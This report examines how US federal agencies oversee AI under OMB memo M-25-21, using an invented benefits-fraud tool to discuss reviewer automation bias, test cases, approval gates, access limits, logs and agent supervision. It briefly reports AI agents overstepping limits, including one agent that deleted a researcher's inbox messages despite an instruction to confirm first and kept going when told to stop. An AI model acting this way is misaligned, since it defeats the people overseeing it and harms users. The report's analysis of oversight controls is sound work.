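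The seriousness of the shortage depends on the number of cases. Careful review in the example takes about one employee, a modest cost when the tool wrongly flags 4,950 people a year. A program with ten million claims would need about a hundred employees for this work, which a manager could fairly call untenable. M-25-21 makes no exception for a shortage of staff, although the Chief AI Officer could consider a waiver if the oversight requirement would seriously impede critical operations. Without a waiver, the agency would have to flag fewer claims, limit the tool to sorting the queue, or stop using it. The agency could also keep every flag and shorten the reviews, and it could still truthfully state that a person reviews each one.

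## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

An attestation that a person reviews every flag is worth little unless reviewers notice and correct the wrong flags. Researchers have measured how well people do this in benefits work, child protection, hiring and medicine. The results range from worse than guessing to better than experts working without AI.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

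Much of the skepticism about human reviewers goes back to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials are free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

Green argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they tend to accept wrong advice and often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. Green also argued that the policies therefore help agencies adopt faulty algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the reviewer, and the vendor and the agency's leaders can avoid responsibility if the algorithm harms someone. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before adopting it, and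 submit that evidence to public review. M-25-21 requires neither step.

Later experiments mostly concern Green's first claim and support a weaker version of it. Reviewers often miss errors, but some professionals catch them under the right conditions.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead an examiner to stop a payment because the tool wrongly flagged it, or to overlook a fraudulent claim because the tool did not flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind of mistake.

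Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, work that resembles a claims examiner's. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers scripted the suggestions so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

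On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38% correctly. Caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion answered only 18.5% correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers missed questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

Experience did little to protect caseworkers from chatbot errors. The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots.

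An examiner with a claimant's file open should do better than the caseworkers did, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up and only 4% of them were very familiar with the material. But an examiner with three minutes for each flag may not look much up either.

The chatbot still raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, because most of its suggestions were right. An agency that measured only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude from this improvement that its staff were catching the AI's mistakes.

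### Following advice selectively

People may also follow advice when it suits their prejudices and reject it when it does not, which is called selective adherence. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional considered 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from each pair.

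About a third of the participants worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

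Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it in favor of applicants they already preferred. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination and might perpetuate it.

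The participants may have had a financial reason to accept the discriminatory advice. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a task, and the generic AI predicted this more accurately than the fair one (about 92% compared with 85%). In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore shows that noticing discrimination may not be enough to make people reject it, not that people fail to notice it. Claims examiners whose managers judged them on the money they saved would face a similar temptation.

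*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on judges who were given risk scores to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An agency can look for a similar pattern by comparing how often examiners clear wrong flags for different groups of claimants.

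### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer who distrusts the AI can do harm by overriding it when it is right. The food stamp experiment found this problem too. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, further gains in its accuracy helped caseworkers less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau."

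A large number of overrides is therefore not good evidence of careful oversight. If an examiner overrides a correct fraud flag, the agency pays a fraudulent claim, but the override still appears in its records as independent judgment.

Attempts to reduce automation bias can make this problem worse. The researchers noted that warnings about a chatbot's limits might also reduce trust in its correct suggestions. An examiner who has learned that most of the fraud tool's flags are wrong may start dismissing them without reading the files. Training should therefore cover how to tell correct flags from wrong ones, as well as how often the tool errs.

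### Where people and AI did well together

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. Because of a technical glitch, some of the tool's input data was incorrect, often with a zero where a family had a relevant history, so the workers saw some wrong scores.

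De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores on the workers' screens with the scores the tool should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

This is good evidence because the errors were real and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. However, most of the errors were small, so it is weaker evidence of how workers would handle a wildly wrong score. "Wrong" also meant only that the tool had miscalculated the score, so the comparison could not identify correctly calculated scores that were still wrong about a child.

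*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a child protection tool, with a sample of 4,681. Teams saw the tool's scores for some households but not others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when the teams saw the scores, although the workers did not follow them mechanically. A social worker read the scores aloud to the group, which gave colleagues a chance to question them.

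The largest success was in medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also gave the radiologists advice on the images.

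Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (*The Lancet*, 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. An earlier analysis of 80,033 women, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

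The trial shows that radiologists and AI can do better together than two radiologists alone, but it measured only their combined performance, not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. A good tool can improve overall results even if its users accept most of its errors, as happened with the food stamp chatbot.

AI can also make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. The AI helped them find 16 cancers they had missed, but they missed 39 they had found without it. False alarms, however, fell from 33% of the healthy mammograms to 14%. The AI's settings suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged too few mammograms in this set, where cancer was common.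 A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it moved a fraud detection tool to a program with much more fraud without changing the tool's threshold.

### Why some reviewers do better

Besides the tool's output, the Allegheny workers had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records, whereas the food stamp caseworkers had only the question, the chatbot and their memory. A claims examiner would lose this independent information if the agency used AI both to flag claims and to summarize the files, and the summary might leave out the letter that showed the flag was wrong.

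Reviewers may also do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the image went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement performed better than conventional reading. Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the AI's advice and also did well, so hiding the advice is not essential. Still, an agency could have examiners judge a sample of claims without knowing which the tool had flagged, then compare their judgments with the flags.

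Disagreeing with the AI should not take more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra effort, and people with favorable views of AI also corrected fewer. A claims office creates the same extra effort if an examiner can uphold an AI's flag with one click but must write a paragraph to clear it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

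Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they have expertise and a real stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who had little reason to take care over questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. In the military identification experiment *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy.

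But expertise is not enough. The food stamp caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and the people who followed the discriminatory AI were hiring and lending professionals. Working conditions also matter. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people rely too much on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short, and rely on it less when they have to answer for their decisions.

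Researchers disagree about whether automation bias is a greater risk in diagnosis or in prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate it with diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and associate needless overriding with predictions about the future. The 2025 survey found that most of the studies showing automation bias involved predictions, which are harder to make. An examiner can check a fraud flag by telephoning an employer or landlord, because whether a claim is fraudulent is a question about the present, but nobody can check a prediction that a child will be harmed next year this way.

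### Testing reviewers with known errors

An agency can test its own reviewers instead of relying on other people's experiments. It can slip cases with known answers into their normal work and count how many they get right. Airport security has done this for more than twenty years.

The Federal Aviation Administration introduced the technique, called Threat Image Projection, with new baggage scanners, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport screening after the September 2001 attacks, uses the results to measure screeners' performance. The tests also keep screeners attentive and give them practice with objects they rarely see.

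According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the security director at each airport must check screeners' scores monthly and send those who fall below a target for more training. TSA headquarters also uses the scores to improve the collection of images. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it checks whether an image that many screeners miss is unrealistically difficult.

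The program also had serious weaknesses. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results. Some new scanners were incompatible with the software, so staff had turned the tests off, and some older scanners could not upload results automatically. Headquarters did not analyze the data it received for national trends. An agency with several claims offices could easily repeat these mistakes by ordering tests without checking that every office runs them.

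TSA also tests screeners by sending people with hidden weapons through checkpoints. When it hired a contractor in 2015 to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests by local TSA staff. Officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. Several airports had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognize, and some used new hires or employees of other government agencies. A benefits agency would have a similar problem if the claims manager, who wants good scores, chose the test cases and knew when they would appear, so an office outside the claims operation should run the test.

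For the fraud tool, that office could take old claims that the tool flags and that investigators have already resolved. The set should include both honest and fraudulent claims, so that an examiner cannot get a good score by clearing everything. Staff would update the dates, remove personal details and put the claims in the ordinary queue. The system would have to block any letter or payment change triggered by a test claim. Examiners should know that tests occur but not which claims are tests, and they should get the correct answers afterwards.

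Test cases need to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that the threat images used to test screeners sometimes look unrealistic. A screener who notices this may realize it is a test without identifying the gun. An examiner might likewise realize that an old claim is a test because it is on an outdated form.

A test with more errors than reviewers would normally see will also make them look better than they are, because people find more when they expect to find something. Radiologists found 81% of cancers in the reader study, where half the images showed cancer, but radiologists had found only 61% of the same cancers in the original screening, where cancer was rare. This is a small problem for the fraud tool, because most of its flags are wrong anyway, but a much bigger one for an accurate translation tool, whose reviewers might see hundreds of correct sentences before one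 with a mistake.

Reviewers may also catch one kind of error better than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to accept ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offenses. The benefits agency should therefore report examiners' results on honest and fraudulent claims separately.

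A modest test can measure how well the whole office catches wrong flags, but not how well each examiner does. Suppose the agency inserts 200 wrongly flagged honest claims over a year and examiners clear 120 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which is precise enough to show that examiners miss many wrong flags. At half an hour per claim, the test would take 100 hours of examiners' time. If one examiner received 20 of the claims and cleared 12, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%. That is too wide to justify disciplining the examiner, who could still learn from the mistakes.

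M-25-21 does not mention tests of this kind, but an agency could use one to meet its duty to assess operators.

### How many wrong flags survive review

In the invented example, the tool wrongly flags 4,950 honest claims a year and correctly flags 800 fraudulent ones. The number of honest people who lose payments depends on how many of the wrong flags examiners correct. The last column assumes that examiners uphold 90% of the correct flags, or 720.

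| Wrong flags corrected | Honest claims still treated as fraud | Share of upheld flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,980 | 27% |
| 80% | 990 | 42% |
| 95% | About 250 | 74% |

At 60%, nearly three-quarters of the people examiners treat as fraudsters are honest. None of the studies measured this task, but 60% is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Even on easy questions, the food stamp caseworkers were right only 30% of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion.

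A correction rate of 95% is not necessarily good either. Examiners could reach it by clearing 95% of all flags at random. That would leave only about 250 honest people wrongly accused, but it would also clear 760 of the 800 fraudulent claims, making the tool almost useless. The agency needs to know both how many wrong flags its examiners clear and how many correct flags they uphold.

With these figures in the impact assessment, the official who signs would know whether the remaining risk is closer to 250 wrongly stopped payments or 1,980. A small trial with test claims before launch would provide an estimate, and tests during operation would show whether it still held.

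If examiners correct only 60% of wrong flags and the agency cannot improve on that, it can use the stricter threshold described earlier, though it would then miss more fraud. The tool would wrongly flag 990 honest claims, and examiners would leave 396 of those errors uncorrected, compared with 1,980 under the looser threshold.

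## How attested oversight differs from technical oversight

The benefits agency could assure claimants in two ways that the fraud tool will not stop a payment by itself. An official could state in writing that an examiner reviews every flag first, or programmers could make the payment system reject any stop order that lacks an examiner's approval. The written statement is an attestation. It records an accountable person's claim that the oversight exists, but the software may not behave that way. The approval check is a technical oversight mechanism, which makes an unreviewed stop impossible as long as it works. Other technical mechanisms include logs, which make the AI's actions visible, and the ability to restore an earlier version of the tool, which makes its actions reversible.

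M-25-21 relies mainly on documents. Its clause on human oversight mentions one technical mechanism, the fail-safe, and leaves agencies to decide whether they need approval steps, access limits or logs of examiners' decisions. An agency could therefore have a complete risk file and little technical evidence that anyone oversees the tool.

### What attestation means in computer security

In computer security, "attestation" is a way for a computer to prove which software it is running. A security chip calculates a short code, called a fingerprint, from the software's contents and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. A second computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprints differ.

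Cryptographic attestation could help the benefits agency if the vendor runs the fraud tool on its own servers. If the agency tested version 3.1 and the vendor's equipment supports attestation, the agency could confirm that version 3.1 is still running. It would not learn whether that version is accurate or whether examiners read the claims it flags. A machine can produce thousands of these attestations a day without anyone being accountable for the tool, whereas an official who signs for the risks accepts responsibility for using it.

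### Forced approval before an action takes effect

With forced approval, the tool's flag creates only a draft order. The payment system puts the draft in an examiner's queue with the supporting evidence. The examiner approves or rejects it, and the system checks that this examiner has the authority to decide. The payment can stop only after the examiner's approval and this check.

The check has to be built into the payment system, because telling an AI to wait for permission is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

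Staff can prove that the approval step works by checking that the system blocks an unapproved test payment, but this test doesn't show that examiners review real claims carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A claims examiner would have the same difficulty with a screen that asked for approval of "action 7B" without showing that a family would lose its payment.

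Forced approval takes staff time and causes delay. The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying a claim while it waits for review. If payments continue, the agency may lose money to fraud whenever the queue grows. If the system holds payments until someone reviews the claim, claimants go without money during the backlog, and the tool has in effect stopped their payments by itself.

### Limits on what the system can access

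An access limit determines which data the AI can read and which systems it can change. The agency might let the fraud tool read claims and write to the examiners' queue but give it no account in the payment system. Even if the tool flagged every claim, it could not stop a payment itself. Staff can verify the limit by listing the tool's permissions and trying to exceed them.

Access limits often fail because they are too broad. A hurried project team may let the tool use a manager's account, or add a permission for a pilot and forget to remove it. Even a correct limit may not prevent the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the scope of the task. Without changing any payments, an agent with permission to write to claimants could send 4,950 honest people a letter accusing them of fraud.

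In the playbook for its risk framework, NIST suggests the related control of using business rules to restrict an AI's outputs in certain contexts. For example, the benefits agency could program the system to ignore shared addresses in a county hit by a hurricane.

Access limits take little work to run, although someone must review the permissions whenever the tool or its job changes. The bigger drawback is that the agency gives up some automation, because a person has to finish the tasks the tool starts.

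### Logs of inputs, outputs and human decisions

A useful log for the fraud tool would record, for each claim, the version of the tool, the data it received, its score, the information on the examiner's screen, the examiner's decision and the time of each step. An auditor could use the log to calculate how quickly each examiner works and how often each one rejects a flag.

A log can disprove an attestation more easily than it can confirm one. If an examiner opened and upheld 60 flags in half an hour, the examiner did not read the files properly. But if a file was open for 20 minutes, the examiner may have read every page or left the desk. An examiner who knows that managers check the times may also leave files open to appear thorough.

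Logs fail when staff share accounts, when an administrator can edit the entries, or when the log omits the tool's version. Storage is usually cheap, but a detailed log is also a second copy of claimants' medical and financial information, which the agency must protect.

### Alarms for falling performance

An alarm alerts staff when a measurement crosses a threshold. An agency needs alarms because a system's performance can change after deployment, which NIST calls drift.

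In the invented example, the fraud tool flags about 111 claims a week, and the number will vary by chance even if nothing is wrong. Assuming claims arrive steadily, an alarm set at 10% above normal would go off by mistake in about eight weeks of the year, and one set at 20% above normal would do so in about one week. Now suppose the tool starts to flag 6% of honest claims instead of 5%, which would add 990 wrong flags a year. The more sensitive alarm would go off in about three-quarters of weeks, and the less sensitive one in only about 40%. Many managers would choose the less sensitive alarm to avoid investigating false alarms, and might then take a few weeks longer to notice a real problem.

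The alarm's settings and history show what the agency was watching and when it had a warning, but not whether anyone responded. The agency should therefore also record who received each alert and what that person did. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the system is working well, because automated monitoring cannot catch every problem.

### Tested stop and rollback functions

A stop function switches the AI off, and a rollback restores an earlier version or reverses what the AI did. To test both, staff could shut down the fraud tool one morning, time how long the flags take to stop, work without the tool for a few hours and then restore last month's version. A successful test proves only that those staff could do this that day. The agency might still fail later if the only person with the password is on leave or the vendor has retired the old version.

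Staff may need only minutes to restore last month's version of the software, but claimants whose payments stopped will still be short of money. To find and repay them, the agency needs a log of which version flagged which claims. Repayment can't reverse other effects of the missed payments, such as an eviction.

To stop the tool safely, the agency needs another way to do the work. In the example, spot checks and tips find 300 frauds a year and the tool finds 800, so relying on spot checks and tips for two weeks would miss about 19 frauds. That is a small loss if the tool is malfunctioning. Keeping staff who can work without it may be harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge identified in 1983: the more a system can do, the more its operators lose the skills they need to take over. Regular practice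 without the tool would help examiners keep those skills.

### Which logs are federal records

An auditor can't examine a log that the agency or its vendor has deleted. The Federal Records Act governs whether an agency may delete one. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a National Archives and Records Administration memorandum dated 21 August 2026, explains how the act applies to prompts, outputs and audit trails (logs of what users did in an AI system).

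Under the memorandum, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether material from the platform becomes a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it, brought it into an agency system or must keep it to meet a legal or business obligation. Leaving an audit trail in the AI system does not make the trail a record, but capturing it for an investigation, for example, does. Material on an outside platform such as ChatGPT is not necessarily in the agency's possession for this purpose.

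Under this approach, agencies don't have to keep every abandoned query. One of NARA's examples is an employee who asks an AI some early questions for a white paper, changes topic and never uses the answers. But investigators often learn only later which entries mattered. If a claimant complains in June about a flag from January, the vendor may already have overwritten the log that would have explained the flag. Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

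An agency needs an approved schedule before it can destroy a federal record, but some schedules let it do so quickly. It may destroy a "transitory" record, which it needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as it has no further use for it. It may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the later record that the intermediary one was used to produce. A log that supports the denial of a benefit should not count as transitory, because the agency may need it for an appeal. But if an examiner used an AI summary to write the denial letter, the agency could arguably treat the summary as intermediary and delete it once the letter exists. The appeals officer could not then check whether the summary had left out evidence that favored the claimant.

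The benefits agency could avoid most of these problems before launch by naming the approval log in the risk file as its evidence of oversight, arranging to copy the log regularly from the vendor's system into its own, and setting a retention period that outlasts any appeal. M-25-21 requires the agency to document how it carries out human oversight, so if the log is part of that documentation, the agency has a good argument that the log is a federal record. NARA leaves that decision mainly to each agency, and its memorandum does not cover AI governance or the separate rules on preserving evidence for lawsuits.

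### Matching claims to evidence

The table pairs statements that officials might make about the fraud tool with evidence that could support them.

| Attested claim | Document that carries it | Technical evidence that would confirm it | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person approves each denial" | The signed impact assessment | An approval log with times and rejection rates | Whether the approver exercised judgment |
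| "The tool cannot stop a payment" | The agency's record of its oversight arrangements | A list of the tool's permissions and a failed attempt to exceed them | Whether examiners stop payments whenever the tool flags a claim |
| "The flag is not a principal basis for the decision" | The determination | A comparison of decisions made with and without the flag | How much the flag influenced a particular examiner |
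| "We monitor performance" | The inventory answer on monitoring | Alarm settings, dated alerts and a record of each response | Whether the agency is measuring the errors that matter most |
| "The tool has a fail-safe" | The inventory answer on the fail-safe | A dated test showing how long the shutdown took | Whether anyone would decide to use it in time |
| "The tool we tested is the tool we use" | The signed impact assessment | A version log or a matching cryptographic fingerprint | Whether the test resembled real claims |

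In most rows, the technical evidence confirms what the system can do or what somebody did with it, but not why they did it. For the first claim, the agency can narrow that gap by putting test cases with known answers in the examiners' queue.

### What each adds to the other

Technical mechanisms are better than signatures at preventing harm. An approval check in the payment system will still work on a Sunday night in August, when the claims manager who signed in May isn't there to stop a mistaken order. An outside auditor can also test the check without trusting the manager.

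But a log does not make anyone responsible. It may show that an examiner's account upheld a wrong flag at 4:52 p.m., but not that a supervisor had set a quota of 60 claims a day. Investigators who look only at the log are likely to blame the examiner. Technical controls also depend on choices that need a justification, such as how suspicious a claim must be before the tool flags it and whether the alarm should wait for a 20% rise. A signature can connect a person to those choices, although it can't prevent the tool from making a mistake.

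An official can also attest to specific controls. The official could write that the payment system rejects stop orders that lack an examiner's approval, that staff tested this on 12 May, and that examiners cleared 80% of the wrongly flagged test claims. An investigator could check each of those statements, so the official would have a reason to check them before signing. The file for the authorization to operate may already contain some of the evidence, because security staff also need to know about accounts, permissions and logs.

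### Why AI agents strain case-by-case approval

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps, such as opening files, running searches and sending messages. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to look into each of the 5,750 flagged claims, and the agent takes 40 steps per claim. An examiner who had to approve every step would make 230,000 approvals a year. At one minute each, this would take more than 3,800 hours, compared with the 2,875 hours that the impact assessment allowed for reviewing the claims. At five seconds each, it would take only about 320 hours, but the examiner would have little time to read each step.

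Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, so it does not prove that an agency's staff trust the agent.

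More time to review each step would not solve the whole problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. An examiner might reasonably approve "attach file to email" without knowing that the agent had opened the claimant's medical records several steps earlier.

Yan tested whether people could do better by setting rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on an AI model to review them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

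| Method | Share of out-of-scope actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | About 40% |
| A model reviews each action | About 46% |
| The user sets standing rules | About 60% |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent kept asking them to decide. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

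Trained examiners working on familiar claims might do better than these participants, who supervised everyday tasks such as email and shopping. Still, an agency should probably set the rules once for the whole office rather than leave them to each examiner. Managers could decide that the agent may never change a payment or contact a claimant's employer, and build those limits into its access. Examiners would then need to approve far fewer steps.

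Technology companies are also moving away from approve-or-reject prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Alternatives include reviewing the agent's plan before it starts, having the agent flag irreversible actions, and letting people change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through. Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggests that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than giving up supervision.

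Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments. They also want organizations that use agents to rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Rotation would be difficult for an agency already short of staff. Will reported that Rojas, the Agriculture Department official, preferred to limit agents' privileges and monitor the agents continuously.

For the fraud agent, the benefits agency could combine these ideas by letting the agent read files and draft a report freely, and requiring an examiner's approval only before a payment stops or a letter goes out. If the examiner makes both decisions together, the agency needs at most 5,750 approvals a year instead of 230,000, and has time to spend half an hour on each. The examiner must still be able to open the original documents.

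### The Comptroller's framework for banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has described such controls in more detail than OMB has. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for bank examiners. Its sixteen components include separate ones for permitted uses, human controls, cybersecurity, performance monitoring, testing, and documentation.

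The framework's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences of a failure increase, even when the technology is simple. OCC's example is a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. M-25-21 exempts such rules-based software, even though a program that automatically stopped payments to duplicate bank accounts could do more immediate harm than an AI tool that only sorts a queue.

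Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes controls a bank may use. Before using a system, the bank may document its purpose, its permitted users, the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For riskier or more autonomous systems, the bank may test how it would suspend the system, continue the work and recover.

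Under the framework's definition, a human on the loop must have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. A supervisor who can theoretically stop an agent but has 230,000 steps to watch would not qualify. This definition could help a federal agency document its oversight.

OCC's approach is easier to abuse than OMB's in one respect. A bank may consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a system's risk, so it could lower the rating by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Under OMB's M-25-21, adding a reviewer does not by itself remove a use from the high-impact class.

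OCC used AI to prepare the framework, and a footnote states that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." The footnote does not name the person or describe the review. The benefits agency's file would be equally uninformative if it stated only that "a human" had approved each denial.

The framework is most relevant to generative AI and agents, while a separate OCC bulletin on model risk covers ordinary statistical models, which would include a bank's version of the fraud-scoring tool. The framework is not binding on banks, but they can still expect questions about their controls. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, mainly to gather facts.

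## What agencies' public inventories show

People outside an agency cannot see its risk files or approval logs. Their main evidence is the yearly use case inventory, a spreadsheet with one row for each use of AI. Agencies fill in their own rows, and what they report may be better or worse than what they do.

### What the inventory asks

OMB's instructions for 2025 covered AI uses that were in development, being piloted, fully deployed or recently retired. They excluded national security systems, intelligence agencies and most research. Agencies unsure whether to list a use were supposed to list it. They could withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they could not withhold one to conceal a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

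OMB at first shared these instructions only inside the government. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described a version dated 27 June 2025. After a 43-day government shutdown that autumn, OMB moved the deadline for posting inventories to 28 January 2026. Agencies then had to update their inventories, as appropriate, to reflect the April deadline for the minimum practices.

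How much an agency must disclose about risk depends on how it classifies the use and whether the use is fully deployed.

| Classification | What the agency must add about risk |
|---|---|
| High-impact, fully deployed | Answers to nine questions |
| High-impact, in development or in a pilot | Nothing |
| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | Nothing |

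The third class gives the public a view of agencies' determinations.

Seven of the nine questions are multiple choice. For the other two, the agency describes the potential impacts in its own words and ticks the steps it has taken to consult users and the public.

Besides yes or no, an agency can answer that a practice is "in-progress" or that its Chief AI Officer has waived it. A row with no blanks may therefore describe a system that staff already use but have not finished testing. The benefits agency could also answer all nine questions about its fraud tool without disclosing how long examiners spend on each flag or how many wrong flags they correct.

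### The totals for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up 69% from 2,133 the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* incorrectly described the total as more than double. Some of the increase reflects better reporting rather than more AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA's list had grown from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, said the agency had started including research and development uses it had not reported before.

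The 445 high-impact uses made up 12% of all reported uses. In 2024, about 16% of uses were in the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" classes. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, nearly half. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory but very few high-impact uses, which FedScoop found surprising for a department responsible for public health.

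An agency may list few high-impact uses because it has few, or because it has not looked carefully. Dooren said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of NASA's AI in research. The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses, and Bracken reported that the agency's inspector general later called for better classification.

About 227 of the high-impact uses were fully deployed, judging by percentages that Das and colleagues calculated from the inventory. The nine questions therefore applied to only about half of the high-impact uses and 6% of the whole inventory.

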